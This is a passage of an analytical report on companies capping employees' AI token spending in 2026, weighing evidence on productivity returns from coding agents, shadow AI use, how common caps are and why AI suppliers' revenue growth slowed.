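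The official way to exceed a cap is to ask for more, and some managers now have to pitch for their team's tokens, according to Chandonnet. Max Christoff, technology chief of the legal software company Everlaw, supports caps but wants to make it "easy to ask for more if you can actually use it". At Accenture, the employee who wanted a faster upgrade to Premium complained that the support page seemed to block the request, according to Cox.

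### Personal accounts

An employee who has reached the cap can also pay for a personal account. At list prices, the tokens Willison used in 30 days on his two subscriptions would have cost almost nine times the aerospace manufacturer's monthly cap. Free chatbots are another option, but their limits are usually too low for long agent tasks.

When employees who reach a cap switch to personal AI accounts, the employer's bill falls, but company data may end up in an account that the employer can't monitor or close, under terms it never agreed to. Bramwell (2026), in *Token Limits Are Creating a Shadow AI Problem for Accounting Firms*, describes staff who reach a cap just before a deadline and turn to free consumer tools, putting client data at risk. This is plausible, especially in a profession with fixed filing dates, but the article is a contributor's opinion piece, so it is weak evidence that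 this happens "often".

Unapproved AI use was common well before the caps of 2026. In an April 2025 survey of employees in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, IDC (2025) found that 39% used free AI tools at work and another 17% used tools they paid for themselves. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reported in October 2026 that half of workers used unapproved tools every month. The surveys measured different things, so they can't show whether such use has risen or fallen. But because it predates the caps, a company can't blame its cap for all the unapproved use it discovers.

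Other surveys point to motives that have little to do with caps. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned AI tools, and that some had given public tools confidential data. A ban is much stricter than a cap, because it leaves no approved way to use the tool. *Workers are so keen on using AI at work* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the consultancy Deloitte found workers were paying for their own AI and that many kept quiet about using it. They worried that managers would think AI could do their jobs, and a bigger token budget would not remove that worry.

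A better test would compare unapproved use at the same company before and after a cap, preferably with some departments capped earlier than others. Gong and colleagues could study the lower minimum this way because the company's branches introduced it at different times. An employer could do the same with a cap, although employees might not answer honestly about accounts they were hiding.

Gartner advises companies to make their own AI tools good enough that staff don't look elsewhere, according to Dynamic Business. A hard monthly cap works against this, because heavy users who reach it can't use the company's tools until the next month, however good those tools are.

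### Which employees use the most

Huang and colleagues report SemiAnalysis's estimate that coding accounts for over 70% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue. This seems to contradict the leaked remark by Justice Kwak, Accenture's strategy lead for AI agents, that non-engineers drive token consumption. Both could be right, because Kwak was describing data from one consulting firm, while the estimate covers the two suppliers' revenue from all their customers.

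Most of a consulting firm's staff are not engineers, so they can use more tokens in total even if each engineer uses far more than each of them. Suppose that at two companies, engineers spend $200 a month each on AI and everyone else spends $40:

| | Engineers | Other staff | Engineers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting firm | 100 × $200 = $20,000 | 900 × $40 = $36,000 | 36% |
| Software company | 700 × $200 = $140,000 | 300 × $40 = $12,000 | 92% |
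| Both together | $160,000 | $48,000 | 77% |

Non-engineers account for most of the spending at the consulting firm, but a supplier serving both companies would get more than three-quarters of its revenue from engineers. If each company halved its non-engineers' spending, the consulting firm would save 32% and the software company only 4%.

Not all "coding" revenue comes from engineers writing code. In the JetBrains survey, technical staff had used coding agents for coding in 63% of the evaluations, for processing or analysing data in 52%, and for brainstorming in 49%. Non-engineers can use these agents too. If SemiAnalysis assigns revenue by product, revenue from a consultant who converts documents in Claude Code would count as coding revenue.

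Converting documents can use a surprising number of tokens. If an agent turns a 100,000-token PDF into 30 slides, one per step, the model reads the PDF 30 times. That comes to at least 3 million tokens, nearly as many as in the fifty-step coding task. The agent would use far fewer if it made all the slides in one step, or if ordinary software did the conversion.

Still, the recording is weak evidence that converting PDFs is a major cost. According to Tom's Hardware, the example came up when another Accenture executive joked that he hoped Kwak hadn't used AI to convert a PDF for his slides. The executive called this "one of the big token chewers", and Kwak agreed that some tasks used AI unnecessarily. Neither appears to have given a figure. Kwak was also talking about wasteful behaviour, so he may have meant that non-engineers account for most of the avoidable use, not most of the total. Accenture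 apparently wants to cut trivial uses while leaving engineers plenty of tokens, according to ITPro's *What we're seeing right now is just rapid escalation*.

Figures that Microsoft employees shared in a spreadsheet suggest that a department with low typical spending can still have very heavy users. TechRadar reports a median of $975 a month in CoreAI, an engineering division, and $134 in Customer and Partner Solutions, the lowest of the seven divisions listed. Yet the person who reported spending $28,000 worked in Customer and Partner Solutions. Only about 350 people volunteered figures, and TechRadar says the $28,000 could be a mistake.

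SemiAnalysis's 70% is an estimate, but it fits the very high spending at technology companies, and coding probably accounts for most of the two suppliers' revenue. Kwak's remark is a reason for an employer to check its own records before assuming that coding also accounts for most of its staff's AI spending.

### Morale, hiring and careers

Caps can feel unfair to employees whose managers recently praised them for heavy use. Max Kan, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, told Chandonnet that he would feel "confused and angry" in that position. In The Star's *Companies push employees to use AI* (2026), Siobhan Savage, whose company Reejig sells workflow management software, said that firms reversing course were causing "a bit of whiplash". Both were imagining how employees might feel. There is less testimony from employees themselves, though the Accenture employee who was building a tool for several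 clients called the new funding rules "disappointing".

A cap may relieve some employees. At the medical-device company, branches reported that staff found the required minimum of 200 queries a month time-consuming and difficult. When the company lowered the minimum to 100, the number of queries fell by 30%. Repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop, and the number of useful queries barely changed. A cap is a different policy from a lower minimum, but if it also ends the pressure to use more AI, employees who had been inflating their numbers can stop doing so.

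Employers worry that caps will make it harder to recruit and keep engineers. Marty Kausas, the chief executive of Pylon, told Chandonnet applicants had asked him about token budgets. Allie K. Miller, who advises companies on AI, had heard of candidates asking which tier of model they would get. Some hiring managers guarantee tokens to sought-after candidates. Kausas also said engineers would not work at Pylon if it banned AI products. But Pylon's first caps were for non-technical staff and were much milder than a ban.

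None of these accounts shows that anyone has turned down or left a job because of a cap. According to Dynamic Business, Gartner links unapproved AI use to a risk of losing critical staff. That link doesn't show that restrictions cause people to leave, because ambitious employees may be more likely both to seek out better tools and to change jobs.

Evidence about how caps affect careers is equally limited. Brock Simon, a former Bain consultant, said that slow adoption and restrictions on particular tools "really hurt some people's careers" by leaving employees behind. That is plausible for someone who never gets to work with agents, but it seems much less likely for an engineer who can spend $1,500 a month on each tool.

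A large budget has drawbacks for employees too. Huang and colleagues report that companies with generous allowances expect more output in return, and that many employees have ended up working longer hours.

Apple's cuts to AI budgets reportedly made some employees fear layoffs. Lower AI spending could be part of wider cost-cutting, but it could also leave more money for salaries. By contrast, Brandon Veiseh, chief executive of the six-person AI start-up MindFort, told Chandonnet that his company would have needed 20 people to reach its current size without AI, and that it has spent the money for those salaries on tokens instead.

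## Whether the spending pays for itself

A company should let an employee spend another dollar on AI if that dollar brings in more than a dollar's worth of work. Economists call the return on the next dollar the marginal return, and it is usually lower than the average return on everything spent so far. Suppose an engineer's first $500 a month produces $5,000 worth of work, and the next $500 produces $300 worth. The average return is $5.30 per dollar, but the company loses $200 on the second $500.

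A uniform cap applies regardless of what the extra spending would produce. Suppose a company caps everyone at $1,000 a month. One engineer, who is building a new billing system, would have spent $2,000, and the second $1,000 would have produced $3,000 worth of work. A colleague spends $900 on reports that hardly anyone reads, worth perhaps $200. The cap saves $1,000 but loses $3,000 worth of work, and it doesn't affect the colleague. Stopping the reports instead would save $900 and lose $200. But without the cap, a usage dashboard would show only that the engineer spent $2,000 and the colleague $900, so the engineer would look like the problem.

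### What Uber's cap has to buy

Willison used Uber's cap to estimate the value the company gets from coding agents. An engineer who reaches the $1,500 monthly cap on each of two agents uses $36,000 worth of AI a year. That is about 11% of the median pay package for an Uber software engineer in the United States, which is $330,000 according to the pay-comparison site Levels.fyi.

If the engineer's work is worth exactly what Uber pays for it, the tools have to raise its value by 11% to cover their cost, equivalent to a little over four extra hours in a 40-hour week. Employers usually hope work is worth more than they pay for it, and if it is worth one and a half times the engineer's pay, a 7% gain is enough. But the cap is the same for lower-paid employees, and an engineer on $110,000 would have to produce a third more.

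Few people spend that much. Willison's use, about $1,000 a month with each of two suppliers at list prices, would be 7% of the same pay package. Anthropic's average of $150 to $250 a month for Claude Code would be less than 1%, and the tool very likely pays for itself at that price.

The main weakness of the calculation is that it treats both tools as a single purchase. If the first tool raises output by 10%, Uber gets $33,000 worth of work for $18,000. If the second adds 2%, Uber gets $6,600 worth for another $18,000. The combined 12% passes the 11% test, even though Uber loses $11,400 on the second tool. The calculation also leaves out the time that colleagues spend checking the agents' work. And the cap doesn't show how much Uber thinks the tools are worth, since it may have chosen $1,500 simply because it fitted the budget.

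### Trials of developers

Keen users of AI may have been unusually productive before they had it, so the best evidence comes from experiments. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these, in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company each gave a code-completion tool to a random group of developers. Across 4,867 developers in the three trials, access raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. The standard error was about ten percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

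Later trials are smaller and harder to interpret. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has run two with open-source developers. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. In the first, which used data from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

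The second trial began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less, but neither result is statistically distinguishable from no effect. Taking 18% less time means finishing about 22% more tasks in the same hours. If the tasks were equally valuable, that gain would easily clear Uber's 11% hurdle, but the newcomers' gain of about 4% would not.

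METR considers the second trial unreliable and thinks it probably understates the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put people off. Some participants worked on something else while an agent was running, so their recorded times are hard to interpret. Based on its conversations with participants, METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't say by how much.

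### What companies got for their tokens

Company records cover far more people than METR's trials, and they include the use of the agents that raised bills. They mostly count pull requests, sets of code changes that a developer submits for review. Merging a pull request adds its changes to the main version of the program.

At Microsoft, engineers who were using Claude Code or GitHub Copilot CLI in early January 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests over the next four months than they would have without the tools. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) estimated that baseline in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, using the records of colleagues who never used the tools. The gain showed no clear sign of fading. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, and they caution that the number of merged pull requests doesn't measure the value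 of the work.

They also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used one on five days or more. Days of use are a poor guide to spending, since an engineer can spend $5 or $500 in a day, so these figures don't show that returns rise with spending. Absences may also explain some of the difference, because someone who is away for half the week will use the tools less and merge less.

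*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also uses spending data, from a mid-sized software company that set no token limits. The company's technology chief had announced a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, ten months after the announcement, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The paper's main estimate, which adjusts for changes that affected everyone in a given month, is that AI use raised output 1.46-fold.

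Even that figure may be too high, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted, gave average effects of adoption of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The cost per pull request rose more than tenfold, from under $2 to about $19. If the 1.46-fold estimate is right, developers would have submitted about 30 pull requests in April without AI. The tools produced 14 more at about $61 each, or roughly one hour's pay for the $60-an-hour employee in the earlier examples. The $61 is an average, so the last few may have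 cost much more.

The gain was also larger in newer projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (stores of a project's code) created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, which was too small to distinguish from chance. An engineer working on a new product may therefore get more from the same cap than a colleague maintaining an old one.

### Diminishing returns

JetBrains's logs provide some of the best evidence on how output changes as spending rises. Agarwal and colleagues compared each of 404 engineers with themselves over five weeks, so lasting differences in skill or role can't explain the results. Engineers made about 10% more commits in weeks when they used twice as many tokens as usual. JetBrains builds AI coding tools, so some of the use may have been product testing.

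Output also rises much more slowly than spending in data from Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. In the first quarter of 2026, developers in the bottom fifth by token spending spent about $3 each and merged an average of 11 pull requests, while those in the top fifth spent $1,822 and merged 23. The sample was 12,000 developers in 200 companies, according to Jellyfish's head of research in TechRadar's *How to embrace the spirit of ‘Tokenmaxxing’ without breaking the bank*.

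The top group in Jellyfish's data spent $1,819 more on tokens than the lowest group and merged 12 more pull requests, or about $152 for each additional one. If the tokens caused the difference, the extra spending pays for itself when each additional pull request saves more than two and a half hours of work at $60 an hour. Jellyfish also reports that the average cost per pull request rises from $0.28 in the lowest group to $89.32 in the highest, but this comparison is misleading because the lowest group's $3 of tokens probably contributed very little to its 11 pull requests.

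Agarwal and colleagues converted several results to a common scale:

| Data | What the study compares | Extra output with ten times the token use or spending |
|---|---|---|
| JetBrains | The same engineer in different weeks | About 35% |
| JetBrains | Different engineers | About 30% |
| Jellyfish | Groups of developers with different levels of use | About 40% |
| He and colleagues | One company over time | At most 76% |

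The estimates are similar, but the true figure for the first could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 109%. None of them comes from an experiment that changed people's budgets.

Extra spending can be worthwhile even with diminishing returns. Suppose doubling an employee's token use yields 10% more commits and 10% more valuable work. An employee on $60 an hour costs about $10,000 a month, so the doubling is worth about $1,000 a month. Raising monthly token spending from $200 to $400 would then pay for itself five times over, while raising it from $1,500 to $3,000 would lose $500. For an Uber engineer who costs $27,500 a month, the same 10% would be worth $2,750, so even the larger increase would pay for itself. But the JetBrains data are compatible with a gain of anywhere from 2% to 25%, or $550 to $6,875 for that engineer, so they can't show whether Uber's cap is too tight.

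There is some evidence that heavy users get more from their tokens than this calculation assumes. The correlation between weekly token use and commits was 0.37 among the JetBrains engineers who used more than three times the median number of tokens, compared with 0.01 among the lightest users.

Most of the data also come from people who spend less than the larger caps allow. Jellyfish's top fifth averaged about $600 a month, and the developers that He and colleagues studied averaged $856 at their peak. These averages include some much heavier users, but they are little help in judging whether spending above $1,500 pays for itself at Uber.

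Another vendor, Weave, found that merged output per dollar fell by about 70% during 2026, according to Agarwal and colleagues. Changes in prices and models affect that ratio, and it can fall sharply even when the extra spending produces more value than it costs. If the first $100 produces $1,000 worth of work and the next $900 produces $2,000 worth, the average return falls by 70%, from $10 to $3 per dollar, but the extra $900 still leaves the company $1,100 better off.

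### What happens after the code is written

More code creates more work for the people who check it. At the company studied by He et al., the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by software rose from about 19% to 84%. People also commented on fewer of the pull requests they reviewed.

Quality did not drop suddenly. Reverts, in which developers undo a change after merging it, did not rise as a share of all pull requests. But a revert count leaves out defects that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain.

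Entelligence, another vendor, reports a worse result. In its data, weekly pull requests rose 2.6-fold over 12 weeks and reverts 3.7-fold. Reviewers approved 48.5% of pull requests with little or no scrutiny. Reverts are still rare, though. They rose from 10 to 37 a week, or from about 0.4% to 0.6% of merged pull requests. Because there were only ten reverts in the first week, chance could explain some of the increase.

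Even good code may not reach users any faster. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Using code completion and two kinds of agents raised commits by 180%, but the number of projects people worked on rose by only 50% and software releases by 30%. They attribute the difference to human bottlenecks at later stages, such as review. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of newly launched apps did not.

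The study doesn't cover software that companies write for internal use, and new apps may take time to find an audience. Still, if review is the bottleneck, a company may gain more by spending its next dollar on testing or reviewers' time than on another coding agent.

AI use can also take up colleagues' time. In the JetBrains survey, 55% of the 299 employees who answered the question had handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated, and they spent a mean of 1.6 hours a week on it. At $60 an hour, that time costs about $415 a month, more than Anthropic's average for a developer using Claude Code. This cost doesn't appear on the AI bill, and capping the AI use of the person who handles the material doesn't reduce it.

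### The disagreement over limits

Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president and chief operating officer, said in May that it was hard to connect the company's growing use of Claude Code with better products for customers. "That link is not there yet," he said, according to Angelo. He acknowledged that Uber might be shipping more, but could not say that it was producing, for example, 25% more useful features. He argued that the spending becomes harder to justify without that link.

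This worry is reasonable, since Demirer and colleagues found the same gap between writing code and shipping it. But the return isn't necessarily low, because Uber's engineers also do work that customers never see as a feature, such as maintaining internal systems, and AI could save the company money on that work.

*Gartner says CIOs must apply the brakes on AI* (Martins, 2026) reports that Gartner's analysts blamed careless consumption for slowing companies' progress with AI. One of them, Daryl Plummer, recommended "brakes" such as limiting access to models. Gartner found that one in five AI projects succeeds, the same as a year earlier, and Plummer said companies were spending 18 times as much for that success as two years before. Yet 58% of executives told Gartner they had seen a positive return. The successful projects may earn enough to cover the losses on the failures, although executives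 may also be generous in judging projects they approved.

Gartner forecasts that AI coding will cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028. If a developer's work is worth what the company pays for it, AI that costs a full salary would have to double the value of that work to pay for itself. The conservative estimates from Microsoft and from He and colleagues are well short of that. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending would have to rise almost twelvefold from its April level to reach $120,000 per developer per year. That is conceivable, since it had risen 20-fold in nine months.

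Jellyfish says that in March 2026 it first saw someone spend more on tokens in a month than a junior developer earns. This was one user in a vendor's data, and the money wasn't necessarily wasted. If agents improve enough to do most of a second developer's work, spending a developer's salary on them could be sensible, but at the returns measured so far, most employers would do better to spend much less.

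Companies without caps argue that limits would hit the people who get the most from AI. Huang and colleagues write that SemiAnalysis has no cap because its top performers use a lot of tokens. A handful of its employees spend thousands or tens of thousands of dollars a day. Even $1,000 a day would pay for two people on $60 an hour, so these users have to produce a great deal to justify the expense. That is possible at a firm that sells research, where one good analysis can bring in many customers, but SemiAnalysis gives no figures to show that it happens.

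Top performers may also be the people who like new tools. At the company He and colleagues studied, early adopters were already submitting far more pull requests than their coworkers before they started using AI. The heaviest users pulled further ahead afterwards, but the researchers warn that being productive may lead people to use more AI, just as using AI may make them more productive.

Databricks's unlimited AI budget is weaker evidence. The Next Web suggests that companies confident in how their staff use AI see less need to ration it, and that caps can prevent the gains that justified the spending. But the engineering leader who described the budget added that "tokenmaxxing still exists" at Databricks, so the budget doesn't show that its engineers spend carefully. Databricks also sells a tool for monitoring and capping other companies' AI use.

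An unlimited budget has the opposite problem from a uniform cap. Unless employees care about the bill, they will keep using AI for as long as it's worth their time, even when it's no longer worth the company's money. A high cap with easy exceptions is a reasonable compromise, because the heaviest users have to explain what the extra spending is for.

### Why tokens, lines of code and hours are poor measures

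Token counts measure the work's input, not its output. According to Conaway, rewarding token use is a classic case of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. But token counts are a poor guide to output even when nobody games them. At JetBrains, which set no spending target, an engineer-week at the 90th percentile of token use consumed 39 to 240 times as many tokens as one at the 10th, even though the number of commits was similar.

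Dividing tokens by commits doesn't reliably show how efficiently an engineer uses AI. At JetBrains, a week with twice an engineer's usual commits had only about 1.2 times the usual tokens, so tokens per commit were about 40% lower. The engineer would look much more efficient that week without having changed how they used AI. Research that never leads to a commit would also look like pure waste by this measure.

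Lines of code do measure output, but agents can write almost unlimited numbers of them. After adopting all three kinds of tools, the developers in Demirer and colleagues' study wrote about 17 times as many lines, but their releases increased by only 30%.

Hours saved seem to be a closer measure of value, but people are bad at estimating them and may spend the time on less important work. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked in several ways how much more valuable their work was, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but that the project hardly needs.

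Both figures may be too high. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. METR also looked at seven survey respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The respondents were not a random sample, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

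At JetBrains, respondents who had used a coding agent reported saving a median of ten hours in the past week, a quarter of a standard working week. But 59% said the week's tasks had produced "experiments and learning that have not yet brought tangible value". Some of that learning may prove useful later, but a company that multiplied ten hours by an hourly wage would be counting benefits it had not yet received.

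Research on AI and productivity has the same measurement problem. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed studies of coding assistants and found 187 different indicators of productivity, though a typical study used only five. They conclude that the tools can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple, universal answer.

Some companies have begun to count results instead. Amazon replaced its leaderboard with "normalized deployments", a measure of AI-assisted code that ships, according to the Miami Herald. This is better than counting tokens, but teams could inflate it by shipping trivial changes. Scott Wu, whose company Cognition sells a coding agent, said on a podcast that employers should define the return they want, such as revenue growth or lower costs, according to Fortune (2026). That is good advice, though revenue is hard to trace to one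 engineer's token use.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest recording which task each agent session serves, so that a company can compare the cost with what the task achieved. An employer with a cap could also measure the return on additional spending by raising the limit for a random half of the employees who reach it, then comparing the two groups' completed projects, defects and demands on reviewers over several months. If the extra work were worth less than the extra tokens cost, the employer would have good reason to keep the existing cap.

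## How common caps are and what has happened to total spending

There is no reliable count of companies that cap their employees' AI use. The most relevant evidence is a set of interviews from June 2026, in which most of the companies had a hard cap, and a September survey in which 89% of technology leaders said their companies had limited or redesigned some uses of AI. Total spending was still growing in the autumn, but much more slowly than in the spring.

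### Interviews and surveys

Huang and colleagues reached people at more than 50 companies by phone, on Slack and at a Databricks conference, but they don't say how many of the companies had a hard cap. If 30 out of 50 did, the true share could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%, even if the sample were random.

The sample was not random, and companies that send people to an AI conference probably use more AI than most, which gives them more reason to cap it. But SemiAnalysis had little reason to exaggerate how common hard caps were, because it was arguing that AI revenue would keep growing, and widespread hard caps don't obviously help that argument.

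The survey is much larger but asked a different question. Wakefield Research polled 1,500 IT leaders and decision-makers worldwide for the data-software company Cloudera. According to CBINEWS's *AI规模化困局* (2026), a Chinese article on the results, 89% said their companies had limited or redesigned some AI use cases as token consumption rose. *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’* (Kelly, 2026) also mentions redesigns, but the headline says only that 89% of enterprises are scaling back.

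The 89% is not an estimate of how many companies have caps, or even an upper limit, because redesigning a project is different from capping employees. A company that moves its customer-service chatbot to a smaller model has redesigned a use case, even if none of its employees has a cap. A company that limits every engineer's spending on coding agents could reasonably answer that it hasn't redesigned anything. A company can also answer yes after changing only one project, and it may still be spending more on AI than ever.

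Of the 525 respondents in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 85% had limited or redesigned use cases, but only 25% had paused or cancelled projects outright because of unpredictable costs, according to Gibson (2026), in *Enterprises forced to redesign AI projects due to token costs*. Tredger (2026), in *Rising token costs and governance force AI adoption strategy rethink*, reports that more respondents named governance as a barrier (75%) than token costs (45%).

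Cloudera sells software for running AI wherever a company keeps its data, including on its own machines, and companies worried about token bills and data rules are the most likely to want it. Some of the survey's questions also seem to have been easy to say yes to, since 98% of respondents worldwide said they had pulled back an AI deployment because of errors or unexpected behaviour. Warren Olivier, who runs Cloudera's business in Africa, told Tredger that the figure partly reflects better monitoring.

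EY's *C-Suites Pivot from AI Adoption to Unlocking Value* (July 2026) reports a poll of at least 500 American decision-makers, most of whom were reconsidering their approach because of token costs. In McKinsey's *Burning through the AI budget*, published the same month, 93% of respondents had exceeded their AI budgets. Both consultancies sell advice on such problems, and neither result is about caps, since a company can overspend without limiting its employees' use.

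Caps are probably common at large companies whose staff run agents, and much rarer elsewhere. Many companies spend so little on AI that they have almost nothing to cap.

### How unequal spending is

Huang and colleagues, using data from Ramp, report that companies at the 99th percentile spend almost $90,000 a year on AI per employee, compared with about $7,300 at the 90th percentile and $136 at the median. These are monthly figures from Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) multiplied by 12. The newest figures are in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), the November update by Ramp's lead economist.

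| Spending per employee | June edition, per month | June edition, per year | November edition, per month | November edition, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of companies | $7,449 | $89,388 | $10,200 | $122,400 |
| Top 10% of companies | $611 | $7,332 | $801 | $9,612 |
| Median company | $11.38 | $137 | $16.32 | $196 |

The table's percentile labels are slightly off. Ramp reports the median company within the top 1% and within the top 10%, which are at about the 99.5th and 95th percentiles of all the companies it ranks. A company that barely makes the top 1% therefore spends less than the table shows. According to TechInformed, the "median" company is the median among those that pay for AI. In October, 43% of Ramp's customers didn't pay for AI.

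Ramp's sample consists of American businesses that use its corporate cards and bill-payment service. It included more than 70,000 businesses in June, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives a more recent figure of over 85,000. Huang and colleagues consider these businesses much keener on technology than most, and estimate that the median Fortune 500 company spends well under $100 per employee a year on AI.

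The companies in the top 1% are largely venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. Ramp counts the tokens they buy through an API and the computing power they rent, as well as subscriptions for staff. If a start-up with ten employees sells an app that uses $100,000 worth of tokens a month, Ramp's data would show it spending $10,000 a month per employee, even if none of the ten used a chatbot. The $90,000 figure therefore doesn't measure what a typical employee at these companies uses, and capping employees' use might barely reduce it.

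According to Kharazian, 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. If every other business introduced caps that cut its spending by a quarter, the two suppliers would lose 5% of their revenue. A cut of just over 6% by the top 1% would cost them the same amount. Knowing exactly how many companies have caps would therefore be of little help in estimating the effect on total spending.

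### Whether total spending fell

In the August article on caps, Kell cites Gartner's forecast that the world will spend $2.5 trillion on AI in 2026, 44% more than in 2025. Gartner counts servers and other infrastructure as well as software and services, so the total includes what technology companies spend on building data centres. Gartner expects customers to spend $64 billion on AI models and platforms, about 2.6% of the total. In *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, Dubach (2026) similarly estimates that sales of AI to businesses were 4% to 5% of Gartner's total for 2025.

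The $2.5 trillion could therefore grow as predicted even if every employer cut its staff's AI use. A forecast for the whole year also can't show what happened after caps spread in June and July.

Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*, which uses payment data, reports that businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, or about 24% a month. Kharazian reports that total AI spending reached its highest level so far in October 2026, but rose only 1.65% from September, which would be about 22% over a whole year. Token spending and total AI spending aren't identical measures, but growth has slowed sharply.

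The figures for the heaviest spenders are harder to interpret. Their spending per employee fell by nearly 10% in August, and SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), an investor's blog post from 4 November, describes July as their peak. A week later, Kharazian put October's figure at $10,200, up 9% from September. That implies roughly $9,400 for September, well above the $8,000 Ramp had given for July.

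Revisions probably explain much of the conflict. Ramp had already raised its July figure from about $7,400 to $8,000 when late transactions arrived, and it warns that estimates for such a small group are volatile. Comparing figures within one edition is safer than comparing them across editions, so the 9% rise in October is better evidence of how spending has changed than the apparent jump since the summer.

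Much of the recent growth in spending had little to do with employees using AI, so October's peak doesn't show that caps failed. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and their spending had fallen from its summer high. Customer service and support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, which Kharazian thinks may be due to chatbots that answer customers. A company could therefore reduce its engineers' spending with a cap and still have a larger AI bill because its customers are using a chatbot.

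Gartner found that 85% of business leaders intended to raise their AI spending in 2026, according to Fierce Network. It also found that 11% of organisations did not know what they had spent per unit in 2025.

### Why Anthropic's growth slowed

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's account of its 2 November securities filing. Revenue grew by about 47% that quarter, after growing by about 144% in the second. These rates imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Customers' spending with Anthropic therefore rose by about $5.4 billion in the third quarter, about a fifth less than the $6.8 billion rise in the second.

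At the end of June, Huang and colleagues saw no material risk to companies' AI budgets for the rest of the year and expected sales through OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs to keep growing at the same pace. That was probably too optimistic for Anthropic, but they were right that caps would not cause spending to collapse.

Anthropic's revenue growth was likely to slow whatever employers did, because it could hardly have continued at 144% a quarter. At that rate, the company would have taken in $28 billion in the third quarter and $69 billion in the fourth. Caps may also have contributed to the slowdown, since many companies introduced them just before or during the third quarter.

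The temporary withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models is a weak explanation for slower growth in the third quarter. According to Lawfare, the US Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw them on 12 June, and they returned on 1 July. The lost sales fell in the second quarter, which made third-quarter growth look faster. They were probably also small. In its first month or so on sale, Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of what businesses in Ramp's data spent on Anthropic's models. Suppose the two withdrawn models would have brought in a similar share of revenue over the 19 lost days, and customers bought nothing else from Anthropic in their place. Without the withdrawal, second-quarter revenue would then have been about 2.4% higher, and third-quarter growth would have been about 44% instead of 47%.

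Ramp's data shows little sign that the withdrawal hurt later sales by driving customers to competitors. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points in July, compared with 0.23 points for OpenAI.

Price changes are a more likely explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced several price cuts in the weeks before Ramp's September update. A supplier that cuts a price by 20% must sell 25% more volume to earn the same revenue. Businesses were also moving work to standard models, partly through company-wide defaults. This shift lowers the price they pay per token without limiting how much anyone uses.

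Kharazian reports that engineering teams' spending was sluggish in October "despite rising usage". This pattern is consistent with caps as well as falling prices, because most caps are in dollars and allow more usage when prices fall. If an engineer spends a full $1,500 allowance every month and prices fall by 21%, as the average price in Ramp's data did in the month before the November update, the same $1,500 buys about 27% more tokens. The engineer's usage rises while their spending stays flat.

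Price cuts and cheaper models probably explain more of the slowdown in spending than caps do, since most employees at many companies never come close to their limit. Caps could still matter a lot at companies where a few engineers account for most of the bill. Separating the effects of caps and lower prices would require data on how many people reach their caps and how much they would have spent without them.

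### Price cuts and cheaper models

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June that cost had become a "huge issue" for customers in 2026, although it "never came up" the year before, according to the Financial Times. Kell reports that AI suppliers responded to complaints by cutting prices or releasing cheaper models. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the company was seeing "tons of demand" for its low-cost Flash models. Microsoft introduced a dashboard that lets customers track individuals' use and set limits.

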